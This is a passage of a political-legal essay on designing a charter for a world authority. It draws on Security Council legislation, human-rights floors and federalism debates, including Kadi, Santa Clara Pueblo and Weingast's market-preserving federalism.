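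The second case arose from the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya argued that a 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage allowed it to try them itself, and it took both countries to the ICJ in March 1992. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council ordered sanctions to make Libya comply. The ICJ then refused to protect Libya while the case was pending. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) quotes the order, in which the judges held that the duty to obey the Council applied "prima facie" to its resolution and prevailed over the treaty. The parties ended the case in 2003, before the judges had ruled on whether the resolution was valid.

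A defendant finally forced a court to examine the Council's powers directly. In 1993 the Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the tribunal's first defendant, claimed that the Council had acted unlawfully in creating it, according to the tribunal's press release *Appeals Chamber Judges unanimously confirm the Tribunal's jurisdiction* (1995). The appeal judges, whose own posts depended on the tribunal being lawful, agreed to consider the claim and wrote that the Charter does not place the Council above the law. They then held that Article 41 allowed the Council to create a court, because the measures listed there are only examples.

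The tribunal for Rwanda deferred even more to the Council. Talmon cites its 1997 ruling that judges cannot review whether a threat to the peace exists. Courts have said that the Council has legal limits, but none has annulled one of its resolutions. *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter* concludes that legal means cannot stop the growth of the UN's powers, because the Charter has neither enforceable criteria nor a compulsory procedure for settling disputes about them.

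### From sanctions on one country to rules for all

The Council ordered its first mandatory sanctions in 1966, against the rebel government of Rhodesia. After the 1991 Gulf War, it had Iraq's border with Kuwait marked out and made Iraq pay compensation. It then created two criminal tribunals and, in 1999, UN administrations for Kosovo and East Timor. Marschik argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (2005) that all these new functions were still tied to a conflict in a particular place.

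After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September. The resolution ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets without delay and give terrorists no support. It also set up a committee to receive reports on compliance. It did not define terrorism, so each government could apply its own definition.

Much of the text came from a treaty on terrorist financing that only four countries had joined by then (Musmeci, 2023, *Taking Stock*). The Council made those parts compulsory for every country without a prior public debate, but left out the treaty's definition of the acts it covered. Costa Rica's representative told the General Assembly that the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time in history.

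In July 2002, the Security Council granted temporary immunity from the new International Criminal Court to peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court's treaty. Resolution 1422 asked the court not to investigate or prosecute them for 12 months. The United States, which had not joined, had vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia to get protection for its own personnel. The treaty lets the Council request a 12-month delay, but critics thought its drafters had meant this for particular cases, not for a whole class of people in advance. France was one of these critics, but it voted for the resolution.

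In April 2004, Resolution 1540 required all countries to outlaw the making, possession and transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by anyone other than a state. Countries also had to control their borders and their exports of related materials. Complying takes a lot of legislation. Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, cites a 2016 review in which the Council's committee counted 64,076 possible measures, or 332 per member.

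The Council's next general rules dealt with people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, many of whom were then heading to Syria and Iraq to join Islamic State. Resolution 2178 (2014) required countries to prosecute people who make, fund or organise such trips. According to Musmeci, no treaty or general rule of international law had covered these fighters before, so this time the Council was not borrowing from existing law. Resolution 2396 (2017) required countries to collect airline passenger data and to develop systems for biometric data such as fingerprints and facial images.

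A duty to watch every airline passenger is very different from an embargo on Rhodesia, but the Council imposed both in the same two steps. It made a finding under Article 39, then adopted a measure under Article 41.

### A wider "threat to the peace"

In 1945 a threat to the peace mainly meant the danger of war between countries. In January 1992 the Council's members, meeting as heads of state and government, declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could threaten peace too.

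In 2000 the Council warned that AIDS might endanger stability if unchecked, and encouraged voluntary testing for peacekeepers. It went further in September 2014, when it determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. But it imposed no binding duties and only urged countries to lift their travel bans. The finding therefore mattered mostly as a precedent, because if the Council can treat a disease as a threat to the peace, it could in principle order every country to close its airports.

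The UN Secretary-General called for a worldwide ceasefire in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The Security Council took until July to support him because China and the United States could not agree on whether to mention the World Health Organization. It described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace, wording from the Charter's chapter on the peaceful settlement of disputes. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a resolution that would have treated climate change as a matter of security.

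### Whether the Council may legislate

The legal scholar Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that Resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers. As Musmeci reports his view, the Charter gives each UN organ its own role, and the Council's is "essentially reactive". The Council may respond to a particular danger, and its measures should end when the danger does. Article 13 gives the General Assembly the task of developing international law, but the Assembly can only make recommendations. On this view, a permanent rule for all countries that is not tied to a particular situation is legislation, which the Charter does not authorise the Council to make.

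Eric Rosand, an American lawyer, replied in 2004 that Happold's main limit does not appear in the Charter. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to have a place or an end date. Terrorist networks have neither, and a Council that had to wait for each attack could hardly keep the peace. Negotiating a treaty would have taken years, and countries that refused to join could have sheltered terrorists. Rosand accepted that legislating through the Council shut 176 of the then 191 members out of the decision, so he wanted safeguards each time it did so.

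Rosand's reading is more faithful to the text, which defines the power by its purpose and does not contain the limit that Happold infers. But Happold is right that Article 39 does very little to limit the Council if any lasting danger counts as a threat and the Council may respond with any measure short of force.

Musmeci agrees with Happold about the original Charter but thinks that practice has since changed it. Under the law of treaties, what the parties later do and accept can affect how one interprets the text. He finds that governments have accepted general rules on terrorism since 2014, and concludes that Article 41 now permits such rules, but only on terrorism.

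Governments' acceptance of the rules is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. Musmeci suggests that some welcome the rules because a vague duty to fight terrorism helps them suppress dissent at home. A drafter who relies on the units' governments to resist the centre should expect them to give way when a new central power also gives them more power at home.

### Resistance from governments and courts

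Countries objected to Resolution 1540 much more than they had to 1373. India, which had nuclear weapons and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, refused to accept duties from treaties it had not joined. Pakistan questioned the Council's right to prescribe legislation and denied that the threat was imminent. Indonesia and Iran said that the Charter did not make the Council a global legislature. Switzerland, the Philippines and Algeria thought the Council could legislate only in exceptional cases.

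The objectors won some concessions. The sponsors consulted widely, dropped a reference to intercepting ships after China objected, and promised that no state would have to join a treaty. But Pakistan, Algeria and the Philippines, which were all on the Council at the time, voted for the resolution.

Governments have sometimes achieved more by refusing to comply with the Security Council than by arguing with it. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, which represented almost every African government, announced that its members would stop applying the sanctions on Libya in September unless the suspects could be tried in a neutral country. In August, the United States and Britain accepted a trial under Scottish law in the Netherlands, which they had long resisted.

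The European Union's judges produced a similar result for individuals. In October 2001 a committee of the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets, and nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. In 2005 the EU's lower court held that it could barely review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2008. It left the UN resolution alone but annulled the EU regulation as far as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had violated his rights to a defence, judicial review and property.

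The Union gave Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen. Its courts ruled for him again in 2010 and, on appeal, in 2013. By then the Security Council had removed him from its list. In 2009 the Council created the post of ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days, unless the whole committee rejects it or one member refers it to the full Council.

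The Council did not hold the assets it wanted frozen, so it relied on banks to apply its sanctions list. If European banks had stopped applying it, the list would have lost much of its effect, which gave the Council a reason to improve its procedure. A singleton that ran the banks itself could ignore a ruling like *Kadi*.

### Whether the expansion has stalled

Wang argues that changes in world politics have made further growth in the Council's legislative powers impossible, and that the Council has largely avoided legislative resolutions over the past decade because of the reaction to Resolution 1540. Wang still considers the existing ones binding. In Wang's view, they are a *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a power for a purpose other than the one its grantors intended, but they are not ultra vires, so a country that objects to them would gain very little from the distinction.

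The claim about the past decade is too strong. Musmeci counts four legislative resolutions between 2014 and 2019, and two of them, 2396 and a 2019 resolution on terrorist financing, fall within that decade. More than 100 countries backed Resolution 2178, and more than 60 sponsored each of the two later ones. In December 2022 the Council also made a general rule exempting humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in all its sanctions, although this loosened members' duties.

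Wang's argument is better supported on subjects other than terrorism. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution by the United States and Japan against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. A rival Russian draft covering all weapons in space failed the next month, with seven votes for and seven against. The permanent members now also disagree about which resolutions are binding. When the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza in March 2024, the United States abstained and called the text non-binding, while China said it was binding.

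Resolution 2803 of November 2025 shows that the Council can still act in new ways. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025) reports that 13 members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained. The resolution, reproduced in Middle East Eye's *Full text of the US resolution for Gaza* (2025), welcomes a "Board of Peace" as Gaza's transitional administration. It also authorises an international force to use "all necessary measures", including to disarm armed groups. Both mandates run until the end of 2027. The Board may take on any additional tasks necessary to carry out President Trump's peace plan, much as the US Constitution lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers.

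Southey (2025), in *The Security Council as Architect?*, points out that the UN itself ran Kosovo and East Timor, whereas the Board is not a UN body and its chairman is the president of a permanent member. She asks whether the Council exceeded its powers by making Palestinian self-determination depend on reforms that the Board would judge. Sierra Leone's representative denied that the Council could suspend that right or make it conditional, and then voted in favour.

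The resolution doesn't state which power the Council is using. It omits the usual words "acting under Chapter VII" and finds a threat to "regional" peace. Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025) attributes this to a deliberate compromise with a country in the region that did not want a clear precedent. It concludes that the resolution probably rests on Chapter VII, since nothing else in the UN Charter could justify authorising force. A world authority's charter could require the centre to name the power it is using for every measure, as EU law does, so that a court or a unit would know what to challenge.

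Resolution 2803 governs one territory, so it does not refute Wang's claim about general legislation. However, it counts against any broader claim that great-power rivalry has stopped the Council from extending its powers. Eight mostly Arab and Muslim countries, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia, publicly supported the American draft. Russia and China had serious objections but chose not to veto a plan those governments wanted.

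### What the veto did and what could replace it

Every expansion of the Council's powers happened when none of the five permanent members was willing to stop it. Because each of them has a veto, this is true almost by definition, and the timing and subjects of the expansions are better evidence that they depend on agreement among the five. *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, Chesterman's report on a 2004 panel discussion, links the growth to periods of broad agreement among the leading countries, in the early 1990s and after September 2001. The Council then made general rules on terrorism, which all five feared, but not on climate or space weapons, on which they disagreed.

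Chesterman lists other checks, such as the General Assembly's control of the budget, rulings in other courts and refusal to comply. Refusal has made the Council change course, as it did over Libya and Kadi. But the voting rules have been the main way of stopping measures before they start.

The veto has two serious flaws as a protection for units. Only five countries hold it, so a small state without a friend among them can block a measure only if seven of the 15 members decline to vote for it. Also, once a measure without an end date has passed, any permanent member can veto its repeal, which is partly why the embargo on Iraq lasted from 1990 to 2003.

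Resolutions 1373 and 1422 show how much an end date can matter. Resolution 1373 has no end date and is still in force. Resolution 1422 ran for 12 months, and the Council renewed it in 2003 with France and two other members abstaining. In 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib had appeared, the United States could not find nine votes for another renewal and withdrew its draft.

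A singleton would always be in the position the Council was in after September 2001, when nobody at the top wanted to say no. If the singleton were a single AI system, giving five copies of it a vote each would not help, because the copies would probably agree, and a refusal has to come from someone with different interests.

One replacement for the veto is a vote by region. The UN's members already form five regional groups for elections, and a charter could require a majority of the governments in each group to approve any general rule. Twenty-seven of Africa's 54 governments could then block a rule, as could 12 of Eastern Europe's 23. No single government could block one, so this system would avoid the paralysis of a unanimity rule, but a country whose neighbours dislike it would still be exposed to rules that harm it.

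Another replacement comes from the debate on Resolution 1540, in which Egypt said that any rules the Council made should last only until countries had agreed a treaty. A charter could let the centre act alone against a particular danger, but make its general rules expire after, say, three years unless most units had ratified them. The centre could still respond quickly to a new weapon, and the units would not need a majority to repeal a rule they had never accepted. A ban on engineered plagues should be in the charter from the beginning rather than depend on ratification, because it has to hold even where a government rejects it.

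## Setting the minimum rules every unit must obey

A ban on engineered plagues protects people everywhere. A charter must also decide what to do for people whose own government mistreats them.

A singleton that forbids war between units but sets no minimum rules for how they treat their own people would protect local tyrants. In 1979 Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, after he had invaded Tanzanian territory. Such a singleton would have stopped both invasions, and Amin could have gone on killing Ugandans. The usual answer is to set minimum rules for every unit, known as a floor. But whoever interprets the floor decides what "equality" or "cruelty" means for the whole world, and can reshape every culture in it.

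### Kukathas, Okin and Kymlicka

Three political philosophers have argued over a smaller version of this problem, the treatment of minorities within liberal countries.

Chandran Kukathas comes closest to setting no minimum rules. He compares a liberal society to an archipelago. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that society is the sea and associations are islands that make their own rules, and that people may move between them. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), Kukathas would give cultural groups no special rights or subsidies, but he would not let the state reform them either. A group also cannot expect the state to enforce its customs, so he thinks British courts are right to annul a forced marriage when the bride appeals.

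Kukathas admits that elites will usually dominate these groups and that many families will bully their daughters into marriage. But he objects to central intervention as the remedy, because people who can capture power in a village are also better placed than their victims to capture it at the centre, and because even a well-meaning centre can do great harm. Australian governments took children of mixed descent from Aboriginal families and placed them in white foster homes, mostly believing that this was good for the children. The policy only began to end in the 1970s. A world authority could make a similar mistake everywhere at once.

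In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), Susan Moller Okin argues that leaving a group alone means leaving its men in charge. Minorities often care most about controlling the law of marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, which affects women more than men. She also thinks that women's acquiescence is weak evidence that a custom is legitimate if they have learned from birth that they are inferior. Much of the coercion happens at home, where the state may never hear of it. An Iraqi immigrant in the American Midwest married his daughters, aged 13 and 14, to two of his friends. The police found out only because one girl ran away and her father asked them to find her.

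Okin wanted the state to end such practices, by education if possible and punishment if necessary. She also proposed that younger women take part in negotiations over a group's rights, since older women often help to enforce its customs. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, Bhabha thought this resembled "divide and rule". A charter's drafters would face the same problem when deciding who may speak for a unit.

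Will Kymlicka takes a middle position, supporting group rights that protect a minority from the majority but generally not rights to restrict the group's own members. He argues that a culture matters because it gives people meaningful choices, so a group that denies its members those choices undermines the reason for protecting it. Okin replies that virtually no culture treats girls and boys equally at home, so very few groups would qualify for such rights. This is a serious objection to Kymlicka, but it also counts against making her standard the minimum rule, because the world authority would then have grounds to intervene in almost every household.

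Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, argues that no government should be exempt from human rights, but that American Indians have good reason to reject review by "the court of their conquerors". He would prefer an international tribunal that also judged how the larger state treats them. Under a world authority, a mixed tribunal could serve the same purpose if it heard complaints against the centre as well as the units.

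### How the Bill of Rights reached the states

The American Bill of Rights of 1791 originally limited only the federal government. Justia's *Bill of Rights of the US Constitution* recounts that Congress had considered but rejected a clause to stop the states from infringing freedom of conscience, speech and the press. Massachusetts supported churches with taxes until 1833.

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the Civil War, forbids the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". The Supreme Court used this phrase to apply the Bill of Rights to the states one right at a time, a process called incorporation. In 1925 it applied freedom of speech, and in 2020 it applied the requirement of a unanimous jury in serious criminal cases. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), most of the Bill's protections now bind the states.

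Some of these rulings took away very little of what made each state distinct. Clarence Gideon, accused of breaking into a Florida pool hall, had to defend himself because Florida provided lawyers only in death-penalty cases. In 1963 the Court ruled that the state had to give him one, and at his second trial the jury acquitted him. Twenty-two states had asked the Court to rule for Gideon.

In 1973 the US Supreme Court interpreted "liberty" in the Fourteenth Amendment to include a right to abortion, which overrode the laws of nearly every state. In 2022 it withdrew that right, although the amendment's wording had not changed. A world charter that used a word as broad as "liberty" would give its judges the same freedom to change the rules every unit must obey.

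A minimum rule can also have no effect for a long time. The Fourteenth Amendment guaranteed everyone "the equal protection of the laws", but the Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in public schools until 1954. Three years later, President Dwight Eisenhower had to send paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black students could attend a high school.

The amendment also lets Congress enforce its rules by legislation. In 1997 the Court held that this power does not let Congress change what the rights mean. A charter should include the same limit, or the centre could use the minimum rules to claim another broad power.

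### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, applies one human rights treaty to 46 countries. It gives each government some leeway, called a margin of appreciation, in deciding what a right requires locally.

In the 1970s the British authorities seized copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren with a section on sex. Its British publisher challenged the seizure, arguing that the book was on sale in much of Europe. In 1976 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against him by 13 votes to one. The court reasoned that European countries had no common view of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge what local morals required.

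The margin shrinks when most member countries agree. In 1981 the Court ruled against Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men, partly because most other member countries no longer treated it as a crime. The Court also has to consider how governments will react. In 2009 seven judges unanimously found that crucifixes in Italian state schools violated the treaty. Ten other governments intervened in Italy's appeal, and in 2011 a larger panel reversed the decision by 15 votes to two.

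A wide margin lets countries differ from one another, but it protects each country's majority, sometimes at the expense of its minorities. In 2014 the Court let France keep its ban on covering the face in public, so a Muslim woman who wanted to wear a full veil there had no remedy.

### A floor without an outside judge

Santa Clara Pueblo is a Native American nation in New Mexico. In 1939 its council decided that the children of men who married outsiders would be members, while the children of women who did so would not. Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man in 1941. Her children grew up on the reservation, but they could not vote in the Pueblo's elections, inherit her home or count on staying on the reservation after she died.

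In 1968 Congress, which has very broad power over Native American nations, required them to give everyone the equal protection of their laws. Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued. The trial judge found that the rule reflected traditional patriarchal values, though he acknowledged that it was fairly recent. In his view, overruling the Pueblo would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeals court disagreed and ruled for the Martinez family.

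In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled for the Pueblo by seven votes to one, without deciding whether the tribe's membership rule was discriminatory. It held that the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 let people go to federal court only to challenge their detention, and that they had to take any other complaint under the Act to the tribe's own institutions. At Santa Clara, the tribal council held judicial authority and had also made the membership rule.

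The members eventually changed the rule themselves. *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that they voted overwhelmingly for the change, and the tribe's code, *Title 4 Tribal Membership Chapters 25 26* (2025), dates the repeal to 18 December 2014. Kukathas could point out that no federal court ordered the reform. But it came 36 years after the judgment. Until then, protecting the Pueblo's control over its membership harmed the children whom the rule excluded, who had no vote on it.

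### Free trade as a hidden floor

A charter can make the units more alike without mentioning culture, because a right to trade or move across borders also limits what each unit can require.

West Germany required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, which kept out cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the EU's Court of Justice held that member countries must generally admit a product lawfully made and sold in another member country. A country can refuse the product only for a good reason, such as protecting health, and a label would have been enough to tell German drinkers how strong the liqueur was.

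This principle, mutual recognition, avoids the need for a single European recipe. It protects exporters, and consumers who want more choice. But it exposes producers in a country with strict rules to foreign competitors who need not follow them. Some customs survive this competition. In 1987 the Court made West Germany admit beers that broke its traditional purity law, but German brewers still mostly follow the law because their customers like it.

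Labour rules are more vulnerable. In 2004 Laval, a Latvian company, sent workers to renovate a school in Vaxholm, Sweden. Swedish unions blockaded the site to make Laval sign a Swedish collective agreement. Sweden relies on such agreements instead of a legal minimum wage. The Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that the blockade violated Laval's freedom to provide services. The treaties exclude pay and the right to strike from the Union's powers over social policy, but the Court still applied a freedom listed elsewhere in the treaties to the Swedish system. Monti II, the draft law that drew the first yellow card from national parliaments, was meant to deal with the same conflict.

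Migration can change a unit more than trade can. Kymlicka argues that individual rights may help a state overwhelm a minority, as when ethnic Russians defended their settlement in the Baltic republics as free movement within the Soviet Union. Latvians fell from about three-quarters of Latvia's population in 1935 to 52 per cent in 1989. He suggests that a minority's homeland might make newcomers wait before voting in local elections, and run its schools and courts in the local language. Such rules protect the existing community but leave newcomers vulnerable. After independence, Latvia denied automatic citizenship to roughly 700,000 people, mainly Soviet-era settlers and their children.

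### Exceptions for places and for communities

Another way to allow differences is to give one unit powers that others lack or do not use. Quebec runs its own pension plan and selects most of its economic immigrants, which helps it remain French-speaking.

Canada's rights charter of 1982 lets any province override some rights for five years at a time, but not the right to vote, to move between provinces or to attend school in a minority official language. In 1988 Quebec used an override to keep outdoor commercial signs in French only. When the override was due to expire in 1993, Quebec allowed other languages as long as French was more prominent. In 2019 it used the power again to stop teachers and police officers from wearing religious symbols at work. The override protects Quebec's majority from judges who apply national standards, but it leaves a Muslim teacher who wears a headscarf with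 little protection from that majority. A world charter could follow the same model by allowing no exceptions to a few rules and setting an expiry date for every exception to the rest.

Autonomy can also belong to communities that share a territory. In Brussels, Belgium's Flemish and French Communities both run schools, and parents can choose either without registering as members of a language group. This protects both groups in a mixed city, but it does much less for a French-speaking family in Flanders, where schools generally teach in Dutch.

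The Ottoman Empire let recognised religious communities, later known as *millets*, run their own schools and their own courts for marriage and inheritance. Greek Orthodox Christians, Armenians and Jews could keep their own family law under a Muslim ruler, though they were not the equals of Muslims. The arrangement protected the communities and their clergy but left dissenters and women exposed. Okin expects group autonomy to hurt women most in family law. Israel inherited much of this system and still has no civil marriage, so a Jewish woman there generally cannot divorce unless her husband agrees.

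### A unit that refuses girls secondary schooling

Suppose that a unit closes its secondary schools to girls, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan in 2021.

**A thin floor** might forbid only killing, torture, slavery and stopping people from leaving. The closure violates none of these rules, so the centre must leave it alone. A girl of 13 may have a legal right to leave, but she depends on her parents, and by 18 she may lack the education to support herself elsewhere. Baccarini and Perhat's *Living According to Conscience* objects to Kukathas's theory on similar grounds, arguing that freedom to leave must include the capabilities people need to use it.

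A tribunal that accepted this argument could infer a right to schooling from the right to leave, much as Marshall inferred Congress's power to charter a bank from powers such as taxation. The girls would benefit, but the same reasoning could let the tribunal order every unit to teach a world language.

**A thick floor** might forbid all discrimination by sex. The girls would win easily, but the tribunal could also rule on all-male priesthoods, single-sex schools and the marriage law of every unit. Although many women would welcome some of those rulings, the tribunal would have authority over religion and family life everywhere.

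Under a margin of appreciation, the tribunal would ask how many other units exclude girls from school. The unit would probably lose if only three of 193 did, but it might win if 60 did, and the girls in all 60 would then stay out of school. The European Court of Human Rights has a partial answer to this problem. In 1968 it held that Belgium could regulate education and largely upheld the country's language rules for schools. But it said that such rules must never injure the substance of the right to education. On that reasoning, a unit could teach girls separately and in its own language but could not shut them out.

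A more reliable solution is to write the specific rule into the charter. It could give every child the right to attend school until 16, and girls the right to study the same subjects and take the same examinations as boys. Units could still choose the language of instruction, teach their religion and separate the sexes. Drafters would have to agree on each rule in advance, and they would miss some abuses, but the tribunal would have much less room to invent new duties.

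The girl, or an adult acting for her, must be able to take the case to the tribunal directly. Otherwise, like Audrey Martinez, she would have to ask the government that excluded her for a remedy. If the unit ignored the ruling, the centre could open its own schools there and protect the pupils who came. It should not take girls from their families the way Australia took Aboriginal children from theirs. Some parents would still keep their daughters at home, and some girls would stay home because they believed it was their duty. Kukathas is probably right that a state can do little about this last group without doing violence to people's lives.

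## Keeping a strong centre from seizing wealth

A centre strong enough to reopen a unit's schools is also strong enough to take whatever the unit produces. Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995) that markets need a government strong enough to enforce property rights and contracts, but that such a government can also confiscate its citizens' wealth. It usually has reasons to do so. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, governments need money to survive, and their most important supporters tend to ask for benefits at other people's expense.

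The power to confiscate can also cost a government money. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will earn 130. The government promises to take only 10, which leaves the owner a profit of 20. Once the factory is running, the government could take all 130, because the owner has already spent the 100 and cannot get it back. An investor who expects this will not build, so the government gets nothing instead of 10. Even a greedy ruler would therefore do better if unable to break the promise.

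### Weingast's five conditions

Weingast's solution is market-preserving federalism, a federal order whose division of powers keeps every level of government from confiscating wealth. Montinola, Qian and Weingast (1995), in *Federalism, Chinese Style*, set out five conditions for it:

1. Each level of government has a defined sphere in which it is autonomous.
2. The units have primary authority over their own economies.
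3. The centre polices a common market, so that goods, workers and capital can move between units.
4. Every government faces a hard budget constraint, which means that it bears its own losses and no other level bails it out.
5. The centre cannot change this division of authority, either by itself or under pressure from the units.

The first condition makes the order federal. The second keeps the centre out of most economic regulation, so that no single body can grant a monopoly over the whole country. The third, a common market, makes the units compete, since a firm can leave a unit that overtaxes it. Without it, each unit could close its borders and overtax taxpayers who could not leave.

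A hard budget constraint gives a unit's officials a reason to look after the local economy, because they have to live on the revenue it yields. At the centre, its purpose is to keep spending within the centre's listed powers, because a centre that can print money at will can pay for things that those powers do not let it do directly.

The fifth condition, which Weingast originally listed second, stops the centre from taking back the other four. It requires the limits on each government to be "self-enforcing", in the wording quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Market Preserving Federalism in the USA*. This means that each party keeps to the limits because breaking them would leave it worse off.

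### England, the United States and China

Eighteenth-century England had no federal constitution, but local magistrates applied much of its economic law. In Weingast's account, new industries grew up largely in the north because magistrates there did not enforce old restrictions that protected craftsmen in the established towns. Adam Smith had given another reason in 1776. Judges had limited an apprenticeship law of 1563 to trades that existed that year, so it never covered many of the manufactures of Manchester and Birmingham. The north also had coal and fast streams, so it is hard to tell how much the magistrates' lack of enforcement contributed.

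The United States fits the five conditions better. The constitution stopped the states from taxing one another's goods, and Congress regulated relatively little of the economy before the 1930s. The states also faced hard budget constraints. Eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted on their debts between 1841 and 1843, and Congress refused to take over the debts. Many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their own constitutions.

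But the limits on Congress also protected slaveholders, who by 1860 claimed nearly four million people as property. The Thirteenth Amendment ended those claims in 1865 without compensating the owners, after the federal government won the Civil War. A charter that forbids the centre to confiscate property must therefore first define what cannot be owned.

China was the surprising case because its economy had grown by about 9 per cent a year for fifteen years without independent courts or secure private property, under a party that could in principle reverse its reforms overnight. Montinola and her co-authors argued that local governments had gained primary control over economic matters, and that Beijing would find this hard to undo. They acknowledged that some local governments put up trade barriers, and that no institution yet secured the division of authority.

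China's provincial leaders resisted a plan to recentralise revenue in 1990, but in 1994 Beijing introduced a tax system that raised its share of government revenue from 22 to 56 per cent in one year. The provinces negotiated a guarantee of their 1993 revenue, but the centre took three-quarters of the main shared tax. China's economy nevertheless kept growing at close to 10 per cent a year until 2010. This is awkward for Weingast's theory, because the centre rewrote the bargain and investors do not seem to have minded much.

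### Doubts about the theory

According to Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism*, the political scientist Jonathan Rodden and the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1997 that federal systems would often not behave as Weingast predicted. They objected on theoretical grounds that the five conditions describe how to divide authority, but do not explain why local politicians would use their share of it to promote growth. A governor whose supporters work in a failing steel mill may prefer to protect the mill, even if this drives other businesses away.

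In a 2006 article, the economist Hongbin Cai and the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined the main arguments that decentralization caused China's growth and found none of them convincing. They attributed the country's pro-market policies to a struggle between factions in Beijing. Anhui and Sichuan, two of the first provinces to break up collective farms, had leaders allied with reformers in the central leadership.

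Cai and Treisman also built models in which competition does harm. In one, units with poor land or bad transport expect to lose the competition for capital whatever they do, so they stop trying and govern worse than they would if capital could not move. *State corroding federalism* describes how competition between regional governments can weaken the centre's ability to collect taxes and enforce its rules. For example, a region may attract firms by helping them avoid the centre's tax collectors. A singleton could prevent this more easily than any existing government.

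Blanchard and Shleifer (2000), in *Federalism with and without Political Centralization*, compared China with Russia, where local governments had mostly obstructed new firms. Their model has four quantities:

- *y* is the extra revenue that growth would bring.
- *a* is the share of that revenue which the local government keeps.
- *b* is what local officials gain by blocking growth, for instance in bribes from old firms.
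- *p* is the local government's chance of staying in power if it fosters growth, divided by its chance if it blocks growth.

The local government fosters growth if *p* × *a* × *y* is greater than *b*. Suppose that *y* is 100 and *b* is 90. If voters or old firms punish reformers, so that *p* is 0.8, the local government blocks growth even if it keeps all the revenue, because 0.8 × 1 × 100 is 80. If the centre promotes officials who deliver growth, so that *p* is 2, the local government fosters growth even if it keeps half the revenue, because 2 × 0.5 × 100 is 100.

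Blanchard and Shleifer cite estimates that Chinese provinces kept about 80% of extra revenue and Russian cities about 10%, but they think the centre's control over governors' careers mattered more. The Communist Party appointed and dismissed China's governors and rewarded those whose regions did well, while Russia's governors had to win elections that Moscow could barely influence. *The Institutional Foundations of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu 2010) similarly describes a system in which local governments run most of the economy and the centre controls personnel. That control would explain why growth survived the 1994 tax reform, since the party could still promote governors whose regions grew.

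The comparison is suggestive at best. It covers only two countries, and the estimates of *a* are for different levels of government. Nobody measured *p*. Russia also started with far more large state firms to protect, as Blanchard and Shleifer acknowledge.

For a singleton, the most important assumption in Blanchard and Shleifer's model is that the centre wants growth, or at least wants it more than local governments do. The Chinese Communist Party had the same power over officials during the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, but it wanted impossibly large grain harvests. Officials competed to report such harvests, the state took grain based on their reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Political centralisation can stop a unit's government from preying on its people, but it makes the original dilemma worse at the centre.

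### Weingast's later position

Weingast's *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* (2007) uses the five conditions to predict what goes wrong when one is missing, whereas he had earlier written as if a single set of conditions explained success. Soft budget constraints, for example, let provinces in Argentina and states in Brazil overspend, and the bailouts led to hyperinflation.

Weingast also put more weight on whether a unit keeps the revenue from its own growth. Suppose 23 provinces pool all their taxes and share them equally. A province that pays for a road that raises tax revenue by 1 peso gets back about 4 centavos. Chinese provinces kept 89 per cent of extra revenue between 1981 and 1992, by one estimate. Mexican states kept about 23 per cent in 1995, and Indian states between 20 and 30. Weingast called the pattern interesting but noted that nobody had studied it systematically. India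 is an obvious difficulty, because its states kept so little and yet it had been growing fast for a decade when he wrote.

Weingast still counted China as market-preserving, with some doubt about the fifth condition. He thinks the other conditions depend on it, but scholars know too little about what sustains it. In Mexico, a formal division of authority gave the states little protection. Carlos Salinas, president from 1988 to 1994, removed more than half of the state governors. Weingast also concedes that decentralisation is unlikely to succeed under a truly predatory centre, which can starve the units of revenue or threaten their leaders. A singleton's charter has to plan for that possibility.

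### A tax on capital that can move

Competition between units does not restrain a world authority, because owners cannot move their capital beyond its reach. A single unit does face this limit. Suppose it wants to tax capital worth 100. A rival unit charges 2 per cent, and moving the capital there costs 3 per cent of its value. An owner who leaves loses 5, so the first unit can take at most 5 per cent before the capital goes.

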